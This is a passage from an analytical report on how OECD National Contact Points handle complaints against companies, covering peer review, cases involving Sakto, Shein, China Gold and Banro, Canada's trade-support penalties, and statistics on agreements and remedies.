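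Critics look more at how NCPs apply the rules. OECD Watch scores NCPs on 38 indicators, and its *Reporting back from a busy week at the OECD!* describes a wide gap between the best performers and the many that have never handled a complaint. But even experienced NCPs can handle complaints badly. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2021* (2022) singles out the Korean NCP, which accounted for eight of the 11 complaints from communities and civil society that NCPs rejected in 2021. Much of that count appears to come from one decision about six companies with business in Myanmar, so it may exaggerate how often the Korean NCP turned people away. OECD Watch also objected to the reasoning, saying that the NCP had demanded too much proof at an early stage and had relied on the companies' assurances instead of examining their due diligence.

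The OECD offers struggling NCPs individual support, including a mentoring programme that began in October 2025 and pairs offices such as those of Kazakhstan and Morocco. But NCPs have to apply for it, and governments fund the Action Plan through voluntary contributions, so the amount of help depends on how much they give each year.

### Peer review

Peer review is the OECD's main way of assessing NCPs. From 2009 to 2024 it was voluntary, and seven NCPs never went through it. Since 2025 it has been mandatory, on a seven-year cycle. The OECD's report for 2024 describes six phases:

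1. **Preparation (6 months).** The organisers plan the review, collect information and draft an initial report.
2. **Visit (2–3 days).** Reviewers interview the NCP, other officials, businesses, trade unions and civil society groups.
3. **Assessment (2–3 months).** The team drafts the report, and the NCP under review checks the facts.
4. **Approval (1–2 months).** The OECD's Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct, in which the adhering governments meet, discusses and approves the report.
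5. **Publication (3–4 months).** The OECD publishes the report with its recommendations.
6. **Reporting back (12 months).** The NCP tells the working party what it has done, and may report a second time.

The reviewers come from other NCPs and work with the OECD's staff. Denmark and Ireland, for example, reviewed Finland, according to the OECD's *National Contact Point for Responsible Business Conduct Peer Reviews* (2025). Reviewers need not have more experience than the office they review. Among the eight reviews that began in 2025, Mauritius joined Sweden in reviewing Belgium, and Iceland, which had never received a complaint, joined the UK in reviewing Switzerland. The OECD intends the reviews to teach all participants, which is a good reason to include newcomers, but a busy NCP may get little advice on difficult cases from one of its two reviewers.

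In 2025 eight NCPs reported back on 68 recommendations from reviews published the year before. They had fully implemented 36 (53%), partly implemented 25 (37%) and not implemented seven (10%). The OECD regards this as evidence that peer review works, and some of the changes were substantial, such as setting up an independent unit for the NCP or an advisory board. But a new website counts as much as a new member of staff in these percentages. The recommendations that NCPs struggled with included those on structure and resources, which usually require decisions higher up in government.

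The OECD also reports that NCPs gained staff, promoted the Guidelines more and received more complaints in the years after a review. Complaints were rising across the network over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of this the reviews caused.

### Challenging an NCP: the Sakto case

Peer review assesses an NCP's general performance. OECD Watch and a few other bodies can file a "substantiated submission" with the OECD's Investment Committee if an NCP mishandles a particular complaint. OECD Watch filed the first one in November 2017, about the Australian NCP's handling of a complaint against the security company G4S. The OECD (2018) published the committee's findings and recommendations a year later. OECD Watch (2018) had a mixed view of the response and called for reforms to the review process, which the OECD revised in 2019.

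The second submission concerned Canada. In January 2016 Bruno Manser Fonds, a Swiss NGO that works in the Malaysian state of Sarawak, complained to the Canadian NCP about Sakto, a property group based in Ottawa. Sakto had close ties to the family of Abdul Taib Mahmud, Sarawak's governor and former chief minister. The NGO alleged that the group had not disclosed enough about its owners and sources of funding to rule out suspicions of laundering the proceeds of corruption. In Sakto Corporation's *Canadian Government Issues Final Statement Closing Case* (2018), the company's lawyer called the allegations unfounded and accused the NGO of misusing the OECD process.

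According to OECD Watch's chronology, the NCP sent both parties a draft decision in October 2016 accepting the complaint. In March 2017 it sent them a second draft, in which it closed the case and stated only that mediation would not contribute to the purposes of the Guidelines. The NGO asked repeatedly for an explanation, did not get one, and published both drafts in April.

The NCP blamed both sides in its final statement of July 2017. It said that the NGO had breached confidentiality, and that Sakto had involved a member of parliament and aggressively challenged the NCP's jurisdiction, while the company's lawyers had made submissions to the deputy minister of justice. In May 2018 the NCP replaced this statement with one that left out the pressure from Sakto and implied that the NGO's breach was the only reason for the rejection. The NGO had published documents that the NCP considered confidential,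 but only after the NCP had proposed to close the case, so the breach cannot have been the original reason.

In its September 2021 submission, OECD Watch asked the committee to confirm that the NCP had fallen short, recommend reforms and a remedy for the NGO, and condemn corporate pressure on NCPs. OECD Watch explained at the time that it was not asking for a view on the allegations against Sakto.

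The committee answered on 9 September 2022, finding that Canada's handling of the complaint had lacked transparency and predictability, had not been fully equitable or fully compatible with the OECD's procedures, and had contributed to a perception of partiality. It recommended that the NCP contact the parties and take "any appropriate measure within its mandate" to reduce any harm the case had done. In a joint statement, MiningWatch Canada's *OECD Faults Canada Over Handling of Complaint*, the NGOs welcomed the decision and said the proceedings had confirmed that Sakto had lobbied.

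Canada's NCP also welcomed the committee's report. That month it published new rules for handling complaints, and in January 2023 it launched a website that shows the status of each case. The NCP attributes the new rules to its 2019 peer review and to consultations that began in 2020, before OECD Watch filed its challenge, though the challenge may have encouraged both changes.

Bruno Manser Fonds gained much less. The committee's answer came more than four years after the NCP had closed the case, and OECD Watch still lists the complaint as rejected. Coumans, whose organisation supported the challenge, wrote in November 2025 that the NCP had done nothing about the harm to the NGO. The NCP was also still in the trade and investment part of Global Affairs Canada. The committee can tell a government that its NCP treated a complainant unfairly, and the government may then improve its procedures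 for later complainants. But the committee can only recommend a remedy for the original complainant, more staff for the NCP or a move to another ministry.

Since 2023 the committee has also been able to act on an NCP's record as a whole. The working party must first propose this, and two years of annual reports must show that the NCP has "manifestly" failed to follow the Procedures for an extended period without a legitimate reason. The committee may then make recommendations to the NCP's government and set a date for a reply, and may repeat this until it is satisfied. This could put pressure on a government that has neglected its NCP for years, though the provision includes no penalty if the government still does nothing.

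## What can push a company to take part or to change

An NCP cannot order a company to attend mediation, pay compensation or change a practice, and it cannot fine one that refuses. Many companies decline mediation. The OECD gives this as the main reason for failure in 64% of the cases that ended without agreement in 2023, 59% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. It credits NCPs with getting better at getting companies to take part. That may be right, but the numbers are small. NCPs closed 23 accepted complaints without agreement in 2025, so 39% is nine cases. In another 30% of the 23, both sides took part but could not agree.

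A company that takes part often does so because of how others might respond to the complaint. Journalists may report it, a ministry may withhold help, customers or lenders may ask questions, and a regulator may take an interest.

### Publicity and the complaint against Shein

Publicity from a final statement should matter most to companies that sell directly to consumers, such as the online clothing retailer Shein.

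In June 2023 two members of the French parliament complained to the French NCP about Shein's "ultra-fast fashion" model. They relied on research by campaign groups. Greenpeace had tested 47 Shein products in 2022 and reported that 15% exceeded EU limits on dangerous chemicals. Workers at Shein's suppliers in Canton had told the NGO Public Eye in 2021 that they worked up to 75 hours a week without an employment contract. The two members of parliament also complained that Shein disclosed almost nothing about its structure, finances or subcontractors.

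Shein co-operated with the procedure. The French National Contact Point's *Specific Instance of the French NCP “SHEIN in France”* (2025) reports that the company met the NCP's chair, answered questions and sent documents about its supplier audits. But Shein insisted that the NCP keep those documents confidential, so the complainants never saw them. The NCP proposed mediation in September 2024, and the two sides met at the economy ministry in Paris on 17 February 2025, 20 months after the complaint. They disagreed about every subject the complaint raised. Ten days later, the NCP gave up on an agreement and began work on its final statement.

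The NCP sent Shein more questions in March and a draft in June, and published the statement on 29 September 2025. It found that Shein had written better policies since the complaint but was not putting them into practice as the Guidelines recommend, either in managing its suppliers or in preventing and remedying harm. It also found a clear lack of progress towards transparency about governance and finances. Shein had refused to provide detailed information on either because it was a private, unlisted company, according to *Intertwining Legal and Voluntary Sustainability Disputes*, the law firm Steptoe's analysis of the case. The NCP recommended that Shein revise its business model as well as its policies, and planned to follow up after 12 months.

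Shein disputed the findings. In a statement in Retail Gazette's *Shein* (2025), it said it had engaged constructively for over two years but that the NCP had not always been the neutral mediator the OECD's rules call for.

While the case was open, Shein put a supplier code of conduct and sourcing policies on its website and published yearly sustainability reports. The NCP believes its procedure helped bring about this fuller disclosure. That is hard to accept in full, because Shein had published sustainability reports for 2021 and 2022 before anyone complained to the NCP, and campaign groups had been investigating the company since at least 2021. The complaint may have sped up a change that was already under way. It did not get Shein to disclose its finances, which the complainants had also asked for.

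Other cases provide little evidence on whether companies follow published recommendations. NCPs issued six follow-up statements in 2025. In two cases the company had carried out all the recommendations, in two it had carried out none, and in the other two the NCP reported what each side said without drawing a conclusion.

### The dispute over determinations

A final statement is more uncomfortable for a company if it includes a determination, which is a decision on whether the company complied with the Guidelines. The French NCP's rules allow it to issue one when it thinks this would make the Guidelines more effective. Only seven NCPs issued determinations between 2023 and 2025, but the practice is growing. NCPs made determinations in seven of the cases they closed in 2025, all against the company. Those seven were 30% of the cases closed without agreement, up from 12% in 2024.

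Complainants value determinations because without one, they may get nothing when talks fail. The two members of parliament got no agreement from Shein, but they can now cite a government office's finding that the company did not observe the Guidelines. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2024* describes determinations and agreements as the two ways the better NCPs produce meaningful results. OECD Watch also complains that most NCPs offer neither companies nor civil society a genuine incentive to engage.

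TUAC (2025), the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, also welcomed the Shein decision, calling it a demonstration that the Guidelines can help start a dialogue and hold companies to account. It called for "concrete fixes" as well, since a finding against Shein does not by itself reduce working hours.

Other companies can also learn from a determination what the Guidelines mean in practice. Steptoe points out that the French NCP looked beyond Shein's policies to how its due diligence worked for particular rights, and that it criticised audits designed only to check suppliers against domestic law. Any company with a similar audit programme now has reason to think the programme falls short. If Shein and the complainants had settled on confidential terms, other companies would have learned much less.

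Companies object that an NCP cannot be both a neutral helper and a judge. Shein complained that the NCP had consulted only "known critics" of the company. This complaint has some merit, because the NCP heard two French fashion-industry bodies as experts in February 2024, and French clothing companies compete with Shein. Bonsucro similarly alleged bias after the UK NCP found against it.

The risk for a company is greatest when the same people mediate and then rule on the complaint. The French NCP ran the mediation meeting and then ruled on the complaint, using the company's responses as part of its evidence. A company that expects this has good reason to say as little as possible in the talks. An outside mediator who takes no part in the later examination would reduce the problem, but would not satisfy a company that objects to any finding at all.

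It is unclear whether determinations discourage companies from taking part. Refusals fell between 2024 and 2025 while determinations became more common, the opposite of what one would expect if determinations had that effect. But cases take more than two years on average, so most companies in cases closed in 2025 must have decided whether to take part long before that year's determinations were issued.

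A company may also take part because the NCP could make a determination, and if the company stays away, the NCP will have only the complainant's evidence. An NCP that only mediates lacks this advantage, because a company can end the matter by declining and face, at worst, a statement that it declined.

### Canada's threat to withdraw trade support

Governments also provide help that many companies want. Embassies can speak up for a company with foreign officials, and export-credit agencies can help finance its sales and investments. A government can make this help depend on how the company responds to a complaint.

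Canada's November 2014 strategy for its mining, oil and gas companies abroad set consequences for refusing to take part in the NCP's dialogue. Companies that refused would lose the support of the Trade Commissioner Service, which helps Canadian businesses in foreign markets, and other diplomatic backing. Export Development Canada, the state's export-credit agency, would also consider a refusal when deciding whether to finance a company that fell short of good practice.

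The NCP already had a case to apply this to. In January 2014, the Canada Tibet Committee, a Montreal NGO, had complained about China Gold International Resources, a mining company registered in British Columbia and listed in Toronto. In March 2013, a landslide had buried a workers' camp at the company's mine in Tibet, killing 83 people. The committee alleged that mining had caused the landslide and that China Gold had ignored warnings. It also alleged forced evictions and discrimination in hiring.

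China Gold told Canada's National Contact Point (NCP) in April 2014 that it would not engage. The NCP's *Final Statement on the Request for Review* (2015) lists its further attempts. The NCP offered its good offices in August, then wrote on 28 November, the deadline for accepting, to remind the company and explain the new strategy. In February 2015 it repeated the offer, again warning about the consequences. The company did not reply.

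The NCP closed the case on 8 April 2015. It said that China Gold had not shown that it was operating consistently with the Guidelines, and that its refusal would count in any application for enhanced diplomatic support or export financing. The company could restore its position by submitting its own request to the NCP or by showing that it had talked to the committee in good faith.

The Canada Tibet Committee announced that China Gold would lose Canadian trade support. This overstated the NCP's position, which was only that officials would consider the company's refusal to take part if it ever applied for support. China Gold probably had little reason to apply. It was the overseas arm of a Chinese state-owned group and its mine was in China, where Canadian diplomats were unlikely to have more influence than its parent. The company had also refused to take part seven months before Canada introduced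 the penalty. The threat failed to change this one company's mind, but China Gold was unusually well placed to ignore it.

### Banro leaves Canada

The threat was also of little use against Banro, a Canadian mining company in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In February 2016 five former employees of Sominki, a Congolese mining company in liquidation, complained to Canada's NCP about unpaid final wages and severance. They said they represented 4,987 former workers. The NCP did not offer mediation, but in May 2017 it recommended that Banro work with the Congolese government to restart the liquidation and get the workers paid. Its *Final Statement of the Canada’s National Contact Point* added that the NCP could make recommendations about Banro's trade support if constructive engagement faltered.

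Banro's engagement with Canada's National Contact Point (NCP) faltered, according to the NCP's *Follow up Statement on Banro Corporation and group of former employees* (2019). The company missed two deadlines for reporting on its efforts, then sent two replies that did not answer the NCP's questions. In April 2018 its chief executive promised by telephone to provide the missing information. The company forwarded a letter it had sent to the liquidator, but the NCP's later calls produced nothing useful.

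By then Banro was insolvent and restructuring its debts. It left the Toronto and New York stock exchanges, replaced its senior managers and moved its legal home to the Cayman Islands. The NCP could no longer confirm that the company had meaningful economic ties to Canada, which it needed to qualify for trade support. The NCP could only say that officials would take Banro's conduct into account if it qualified again. Nothing suggests that Banro moved to escape the complaint, but the move left the NCP with no trade support to withhold.

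### How much of the threat remains

Canada still has the policy, in a different form. Under its National Contact Point's *Specific Instance Procedures* (2022), the NCP can recommend that the Trade Commissioner Service withdraw its support and that Export Development Canada refuse future support. It can recommend the same to the Canadian Commercial Corporation, a state company that helps Canadian exporters sell to foreign governments. The rule applies to companies that decline to take part and, more broadly than in 2014, to those that act in bad faith or unconstructively, including during follow-up. The 2014 strategy said that companies "will" face withdrawal, but the NCP now "can" recommend it and other officials decide.

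The NCP has seldom used this power. OECD Watch's *NCP Canada*, a scorecard for the office, lists one case, concluded in 2015, in which the NCP recommended consequences. *Canada’s National Contact Point for Responsible Business Conduct Annual Report 2025* describes recommendations to three companies on human rights policies and transparency, but mentions no recommendation to withdraw support. The threat may still work, since a company that takes it seriously will take part and avoid the penalty, but there are very few cases to judge it by.

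Campaigners want the government help a company receives to depend more on its conduct. The Canadian Network for Corporate Accountability, a coalition of more than 40 groups, objects in *Taking Stock* (2026) that no Canadian law makes government services conditional on respect for human rights or the environment. Since 2022, companies seeking diplomatic support abroad have had to attest that they operate consistently with the Guidelines. If they do not comply, the Trade Commissioner Service "may" withdraw its services but does not have to. The coalition's model law, written for a separate ombudsperson, would require officials either to follow a recommendation to withdraw support or to give reasons that a court could review.

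Canada has had a similar experience with that ombudsperson, an office it created in 2019 for complaints about mining, oil and gas, and clothing companies. The ombudsperson can also recommend that a company that does not act in good faith lose trade support, and has done so once. The post has been vacant since May 2025.

Even if strictly enforced, the NCP's rule would penalise companies only for refusing to engage, regardless of what they did to the complainants. A company that has caused serious harm can keep its support by taking part constructively, even if the talks end without a remedy. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to get companies to attend mediation, but a weak incentive to change the conduct in the complaint.

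Few other NCPs have any such link to trade officials. According to the OECD, only 17% of NCPs, or about nine offices, told the officials who decide on government support about companies' involvement in complaints in 2025. Those officials do not have to act on the information, so the share of countries where a company could lose support is probably smaller. A trade ministry that hosts its country's NCP is often already close to these decisions and could pass on the information with little effort.

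### Business partners and lenders

Under the Guidelines, companies should also look at the conduct of those they do business with. A published finding about a company gives the retailers, investors and banks that deal with it a reason to ask questions, and makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not know about its conduct.

Piel and Monteiro (2025), in *The French OECD contact point urges Shein to comply*, report that Société des Grands Magasins, a French department store operator, signed a partnership with Shein on 1 October 2025, two days after the NCP published its finding against Shein. The parties had presumably negotiated most of the deal by then, so this is not a fair test of whether such findings deter partners. But Société des Grands Magasins could have postponed the signing, and it evidently did not think the finding serious enough to do so.

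Pressure from a partner seems to have helped in the Bonsucro case, but Bonsucro itself faced criticism from an NCP and could threaten to expel Mitr Phol. Société des Grands Magasins, by contrast, stands to gain from Shein's customers.

Banro's former workers tried to put pressure on the company through its creditors. During the restructuring, they raised their unpaid severance with the court-appointed monitor, FTI Consulting, and informed the Ontario Superior Court. FTI replied that their claim was not on the list of affected creditors and that the proposed restructuring made no specific provision for it. The NCP had by then recommended that Banro help get the workers paid, but an NCP recommendation does not create a debt, and in an insolvency people with enforceable claims are paid first.

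### Where due diligence becomes law

Some governments have turned parts of the Guidelines into law. The OECD has identified 21 legislative measures on human rights, labour and environmental due diligence in 11 jurisdictions. European countries began passing such laws in 2017, and the EU adopted a directive on corporate due diligence in 2024. The laws vary in detail, but the Canadian Network for Corporate Accountability notes that they include enforceable duties to carry out due diligence and reduce harm, and that some let victims sue.

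NCPs have a modest role in these developments. Eighteen reported in 2025 that they had helped develop, or been consulted on, laws or policies that refer to the Guidelines or related OECD standards. Nine said such laws or policies mention them directly or give them a part in implementation. In its new action plan on business and human rights, for example, Japan gives its NCP a role and promises more dialogue with outside groups to strengthen it. But an action plan is government policy, so a company does not break the law by ignoring it.

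A National Contact Point (NCP) can use legislation in its reasoning, as the French NCP did in the Shein case. Under the Guidelines, companies should obey domestic law first, so the NCP examined which laws applied to Shein. It concluded that the French due diligence law of 2017 did not apply, because Shein had no registered office in France. The EU's ban on products made with forced labour would apply, but mostly from December 2027.

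The NCP also thought the EU due diligence directive would cover the Shein group if the group's EU turnover exceeded €450 million, although Shein's Irish headquarters probably had too few employees to be covered separately. The NCP acknowledged that EU institutions were renegotiating the directive. The EU has since amended it, so this analysis may no longer hold.

Shein objected that the Guidelines do not require companies to comply with laws that do not yet apply. This is correct with respect to legal duty, and the NCP had accepted that some of the legislation did not yet fully apply, but said that companies could prepare for it. However, the Guidelines already recommend due diligence whether or not a law requires it, so delays to the directive do not remove the main basis for the NCP's findings.

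French consumer law did apply, and it had a much more immediate effect. According to Mondaq's *Prohibited commercial practices and environmental characteristics*, the company that operates Shein's platform was fined €40 million for deceptive commercial practices. It was also fined about €1.1 million for not giving consumers required information about its products' environmental characteristics, a duty the NCP also discussed in its statement.

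The fines concerned what Shein told shoppers in France. The complaint to the NCP also covered the hours and contracts of workers in Canton. The French due diligence law did not help these workers because of where Shein was registered. The NCP could examine their working conditions under the Guidelines, but could only recommend that Shein improve them.

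## How often complaints lead to agreement or remedy

The complaint against Shein ended in recommendations because the two sides could not agree, and most accepted complaints also end without an agreement. Of the 56 complaints NCPs closed in 2025, they rejected 26 at the initial assessment and accepted 30. The parties reached an agreement in seven of those 30.

Those seven cases were 12.5% of all the complaints that NCPs closed that year, and 23% of those they had accepted. The OECD's annual report also gives a 25% rate of agreement for cases where mediation took place.

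### Why seven agreements is more than mediation produced

NCPs provided mediation in 12 of the 30 accepted complaints (40%), and a quarter of those mediations led to agreement, so mediation can account for only three of the seven agreements. The parties must have reached the other four in some other way.

*Increasing impact, addressing challenges*, the OECD's annual report for 2023, suggests that parties sometimes settle in parallel to the NCP's procedure, for example through a court, another NCP or the company's own grievance procedure. Almost half of the complaints that NCPs closed in 2023 involved parallel proceedings.

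One case from that year took both routes. A union of department store and duty-free workers complained to the Korean NCP about the fashion company Chanel Korea. The union alleged, among other things, that the company had refused to inform and consult it after allegations of sexual violence against a member of staff. The parties settled some issues outside mediation and others in it, including non-discrimination against union members. The NCP then made recommendations on the remaining issues, including a policy on disclosure.

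The OECD credits NCPs with "facilitating" all seven agreements in 2025. This may overstate their role in the four that did not come from mediation. An NCP can contribute to a settlement it did not mediate, since a company may prefer to settle before the NCP publishes a critical final statement. But the NCP may have had nothing to do with a deal the parties made in court.

If only the three mediated agreements count as successes, the success rate for 2025 falls to 10% of accepted complaints and 5% of all closed complaints. The rate for that year can therefore range from 5% to 25%, depending on which outcomes and complaints are counted.

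For somebody deciding whether to file a complaint, the more useful figure is the share of all closed complaints that led to agreement or remedy, because they cannot know in advance whether the NCP will accept their complaint or whether the company will take part. The rate for mediated cases measures only how often talks succeed once both sides take part. It is a poor measure of an NCP as a whole, because an office that accepted only the easiest complaints would do very well on it.

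### The trend from 2023 to 2025

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints closed | 44 | 52 | 56 |
| Accepted | 29 (66%) | 30 (58%) | 30 (54%) |
| Agreements | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Agreements per closed complaint | 34% | 13% | 12.5% |
| Agreements per accepted complaint | 52% | 23% | 23% |
| Success rate of mediation | 73% (8 of 11) | 57% (4 of 7) | 25% (3 of 12) |
| Average duration of accepted complaints | 962 days | 1,067 days | 883 days |

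The success rate of mediation fell from 73% to 25% in two years. The number of agreements per accepted complaint did not change between 2024 and 2025, but more companies came to the talks. If a company that would once have refused mediation now attends reluctantly and concedes nothing, its case counts as a failed mediation instead of a refusal. This lowers the success rate even though the complainants are no worse off.

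This probably explains part of the drop in 2025, when refusals also became less common. It does not explain the drop in 2024, when the number of agreements fell by more than half although NCPs had accepted about as many complaints. 2023 may have been an unusually good year. The OECD called that year's rate particularly high and said that even the 57% of 2024 was above the historical average.

All these percentages rest on very few cases. Two more successful mediations in 2025 would have raised the rate from 25% to 42%. The figures also change after publication. In its report for 2024, the OECD said that NCPs had accepted 35% of the complaints from individuals, but a year later it put the same figure at 47%. With 17 such complaints, the difference is two cases. (The table uses the later figures for 2024 where the two reports differ. The four successes out of seven leave out cases in which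 the OECD did not know whether there had been mediation.)

### Individuals file the most complaints and have the lowest acceptance rate

Acceptance rates differ greatly by type of complainant. Among the complaints that NCPs closed in 2025, they had accepted 86% of the 14 from NGOs, 63% of the eight from trade unions and only 39% of the 28 from individuals. Individuals filed half of the closed complaints, so their low rate pulled the overall rate down. NCPs accepted 19 of the other 28, or 68%.

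Complaints from individuals also had the lowest acceptance rate in the two previous years. In 2023, NCPs accepted half of them, compared with 82% of those from NGOs and unions. In 2024, all 11 complaints from trade unions passed the initial assessment.

The acceptance rate for NGOs in 2024 was only 63%, largely because of New Zealand. Its NCP had received eight complaints in 2015 and, for administrative reasons, did not formally close them until 2024. Without these cases, the rate would have been 83% for NGOs and 64% instead of 58% for the whole network of 52 countries.

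The OECD thinks individuals may have trouble building a viable case and may not understand what NCPs can do. That is plausible, because NGOs and unions often have staff who know the Guidelines and can gather evidence. Some individuals may also bring disputes that belong in a labour tribunal or a small claims court. But the procedure is supposed to be accessible to people without lawyers. If an NCP rejects a well-founded complaint because a dismissed worker did not know which chapter to cite, the NCP is at least partly at fault.

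NCPs received 120 new complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58 in 2020. Individuals filed 71% of them, or about 85, compared with about 13 in 2024. All other complainants together filed about 35, somewhat fewer than the year before, so the record does not mean that NGOs and unions have gained confidence in the procedure. The OECD thinks that NCPs' efforts to promote themselves may have contributed to the rise.

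If NCPs accept individuals' complaints at the same rate as in 2025, about 33 of the 85 will go on to good offices. That is more than all the accepted complaints NCPs concluded in 2025, whoever filed them. NCPs also received 64 more complaints than they closed that year, while their combined staff grew by only ten full-time posts.

### Two and a half years, on average

NCPs took an average of 883 days (about 29 months) to handle the accepted complaints they concluded in 2025, against a target of 12 to 14 months. The average was about six months shorter than in 2024, the first fall since 2021, but still longer than in 2017 (787 days) and 2018 (695 days).

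A few very long cases raise the average, including two concluded in 2025 that took more than 66 months each. Without those two, the average for the other 28 would be at most about 26 months, still nearly double the target. In one of the two, the NCP attributed the delay to the complexity of the case, co-ordination with others, the translation of many documents, fact-finding and its own workload.

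The OECD points out that longer mediation can give the parties the time they need to agree. But NCPs also attributed the delays in 2023 to complex cases and a shortage of staff, neither of which helps the parties reach agreement. The Dutch NCP took 49 months to conclude a complaint against Uber in which mediation never began.

A complaint can lead to agreement quickly. In April 2023 the IUF, an international federation of food and hotel workers' unions, complained to the Swiss NCP about the bank Lombard Odier. The NCP published an agreement between the two in February 2024, less than 11 months later.

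### Few cases have a known ending

An agreement or recommendation achieves little if the company does not carry it out. NCPs planned to follow up on two-thirds of the cases they concluded in 2025, up from about half in each of the two previous years. But they reported only six follow-ups in 2025, compared with the 16 they had planned for cases concluded in 2024.

Even six out of 16 may be too favourable, because follow-up can come years after a case closes, as it did with Bonsucro, and some of the six may have been older cases. But some NCPs may just be late and could still follow up on the rest.

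Two of the six companies had done everything asked of them, and two had done none of it. Six cases are too few to draw conclusions about the companies that no NCP checked. NCPs made recommendations in 96% of the cases that ended without agreement in 2025, up from 75% in 2024. The public record usually doesn't show whether the companies followed them.

### An agreement may or may not include a remedy

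The OECD's figures come from the NCPs themselves. Each fills in an annual online form, the OECD's *National Contact Point Reporting Questionnaire 2025*, which has a section on complaints. This gives the OECD information that outsiders would struggle to collect, including on cases with confidential terms, but the statistics reflect the NCP's view of how a case went. According to the OECD, 2023 was the first year in more than a decade in which every NCP reported, so figures for the preceding decade are incomplete.

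The OECD counts agreements regardless of their terms, which are often confidential. An agreement may include compensation, or it may provide only for further dialogue, a plan for consulting people affected by the company, or better due diligence.

The Lombard Odier case ended in an agreement but no direct remedy. The bank had invested in the operator of Nagaworld, a hotel business accused of dismissing union members and of violence and threats against them. Strikers had also gone to prison. The IUF, a union federation, argued that Lombard Odier should have done proper due diligence on its investment. After mediation, the bank and the IUF issued a joint commitment on human rights. They also agreed to bring other institutional investors together, in a forum the Swiss NCP would help run, to press the operator to respect labour rights.

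This was a sensible result for a complaint against an investor, which under the Guidelines is not normally responsible for providing remedy itself. The most useful thing the bank could offer was its leverage. But although the case counts as a success like any other in the statistics, the agreement did not get the dismissed workers their jobs back, and whether they benefited at all depended on what the investors did next.

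A complainant can also get something out of a case that ends without a formal agreement. One possible example is a Canadian NGO's 2022 complaint about East Africa Metals, a mineral exploration company, and its operations in Ethiopia during the Tigray conflict. Canada's NCP considered the dialogue between the two sides constructive, but they did not sign anything, and the OECD records no formal agreement. The NCP recommended that the company say more in public about its due diligence and develop its human rights policy.

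A case's outcome can also change after it has been counted. Bonsucro's case closed in January 2022 without an agreement, and the settlement with Mitr Phol came three years later, so the 2022 figures would not have included it. In a Norwegian case about the telecommunications company Telenor's withdrawal from Myanmar, the parties signed a memorandum of understanding in mediation but later disagreed over how to put part of it into practice. In December 2025 the NCP found that the company's due diligence had been insufficient. The OECD appears to count this among the cases without agreement, which is reasonable given how it ended.

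### OECD Watch counts remedies

OECD Watch instead looks at what complainants got, and covers only complaints from communities and NGOs. Its annual reports draw on its own database and its contact with complainants, as it explains in presenting *State of Remedy 2025* (2026). It can therefore learn about results that an NCP might not know of or might describe more favourably.

*Remedy Remains Rare* (2015), OECD Watch's best-known count, covered 250 complaints from the first 15 years of the procedure. OECD Watch found that 14% had led to some beneficial result and only 1% had directly improved conditions for the victims. Joseph Wilde-Ramsing, the network's co-ordinator, said in SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* that NCPs rejected far too many complaints outright, and that the vast majority of those they accepted did not end the misconduct, provide a remedy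 or change the company's behaviour.

The annual reports that followed deal with much smaller numbers:

- **2017.** NCPs concluded 18 complaints from NGOs and communities, and 13 of them brought no remedy, according to OECD Watch's *Out of 18 OECD Guidelines complaints filed in 2017* (2018). (The title says "filed", but the 18 are complaints that NCPs concluded that year.)
- **2018.** Two of 12 complaints led to some form of remedy, as OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019) put it.
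- **2020.** One of 14 complaints ended in an agreement, and NCPs rejected five at the initial assessment, according to OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2020* (2021).
- **2021.** NCPs concluded 22 complaints. In OECD Watch's *2021 State of Remedy* (2022) the network decided that, with a few exceptions, the system was not "an effective pathway to remedy".
- **2023.** A "notable majority" of complaints had passed the initial assessment, according to OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2023*. OECD Watch welcomed this, having criticised the high rate of rejections for almost two decades.
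- **2024.** NCPs had accepted the great majority of complaints. They facilitated three agreements, and the parties to another complaint reached one outside the procedure, according to OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024*.

These figures can't be compared directly because some count remedies and others count agreements. They do suggest, as do the OECD's own figures, that NGOs now find it easier to get a complaint accepted. Once New Zealand's old cases are excluded, the OECD's 63% acceptance rate for NGOs in 2024 is consistent with the other account's description of a great majority.

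For 2025, OECD Watch says that many complaints have contributed to remedy and changed business practices, but that NCP performance varies by country. It concludes that governments need to pass binding rules because voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly. The low number of remedies is a good reason to doubt that the complaint procedure is enough, but it is weaker evidence that binding rules would do better. Comparing the two would require similar figures for people who sue companies over harm abroad.

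### Nieuwenkamp's reply

Roel Nieuwenkamp, a Dutch official, chaired the OECD's working party on responsible business conduct when *Remedy Remains Rare* appeared. He disputed its account of the system, objecting to which complaints it covered, the total it used to calculate the success rate, and what it counted as a remedy.

His point about coverage was that a count of NGO complaints leaves out the trade unions, which have used the procedure from the start. This is true, but at least in 2024, leaving them out does not seem to have made the results look worse. NCPs closed about 12 accepted complaints from NGOs that year, and OECD Watch counted four agreements among NGO and community complaints. That leaves three agreements for the other 18 or so accepted complaints. On these figures, NGOs did better than other complainants as a group, but the comparison is rough because the two organisations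 may not classify every case alike.

Nieuwenkamp had a stronger case on which complaints to count in the denominator. It is fair to leave out open complaints, since they have not yet failed, and a complaint rejected because it has nothing to do with the Guidelines is not a failure of mediation. But leaving out all rejected complaints means assuming that every rejection was correct, and OECD Watch's main criticism was that NCPs rejected complaints they should have accepted.

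The choice of denominator also matters less when very few complaints succeed. In 2020, the one agreement was 7% of the NGO and community complaints that NCPs concluded, or 11% excluding the five they rejected.

The third disagreement, over what counts as a remedy, is harder to settle with figures. Nieuwenkamp wanted a broader view that included changes in what companies do. The Guidelines support this view, since they recognise guarantees that a harm will not happen again as a form of remedy. A new safety rule at a factory may do more good than a payment to one injured worker, but it does not help that worker, who may have spent years on the complaint.

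It also matters whether a company has changed its practice or only its policy. Shein published a supplier code while its case was open, but the French NCP still found that the company was not following the Guidelines' recommendations. Counting each new policy as a remedy would raise the success rate even if nobody's working hours had changed. OECD Watch's 2015 figures list any benefit (14%) separately from a direct improvement in people's conditions (1%). Nieuwenkamp was right that the 1% should not represent everything the procedure had achieved, but the 14% already included much of what he wanted to count and was still low.

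### Heineken's former workers in Bukavu

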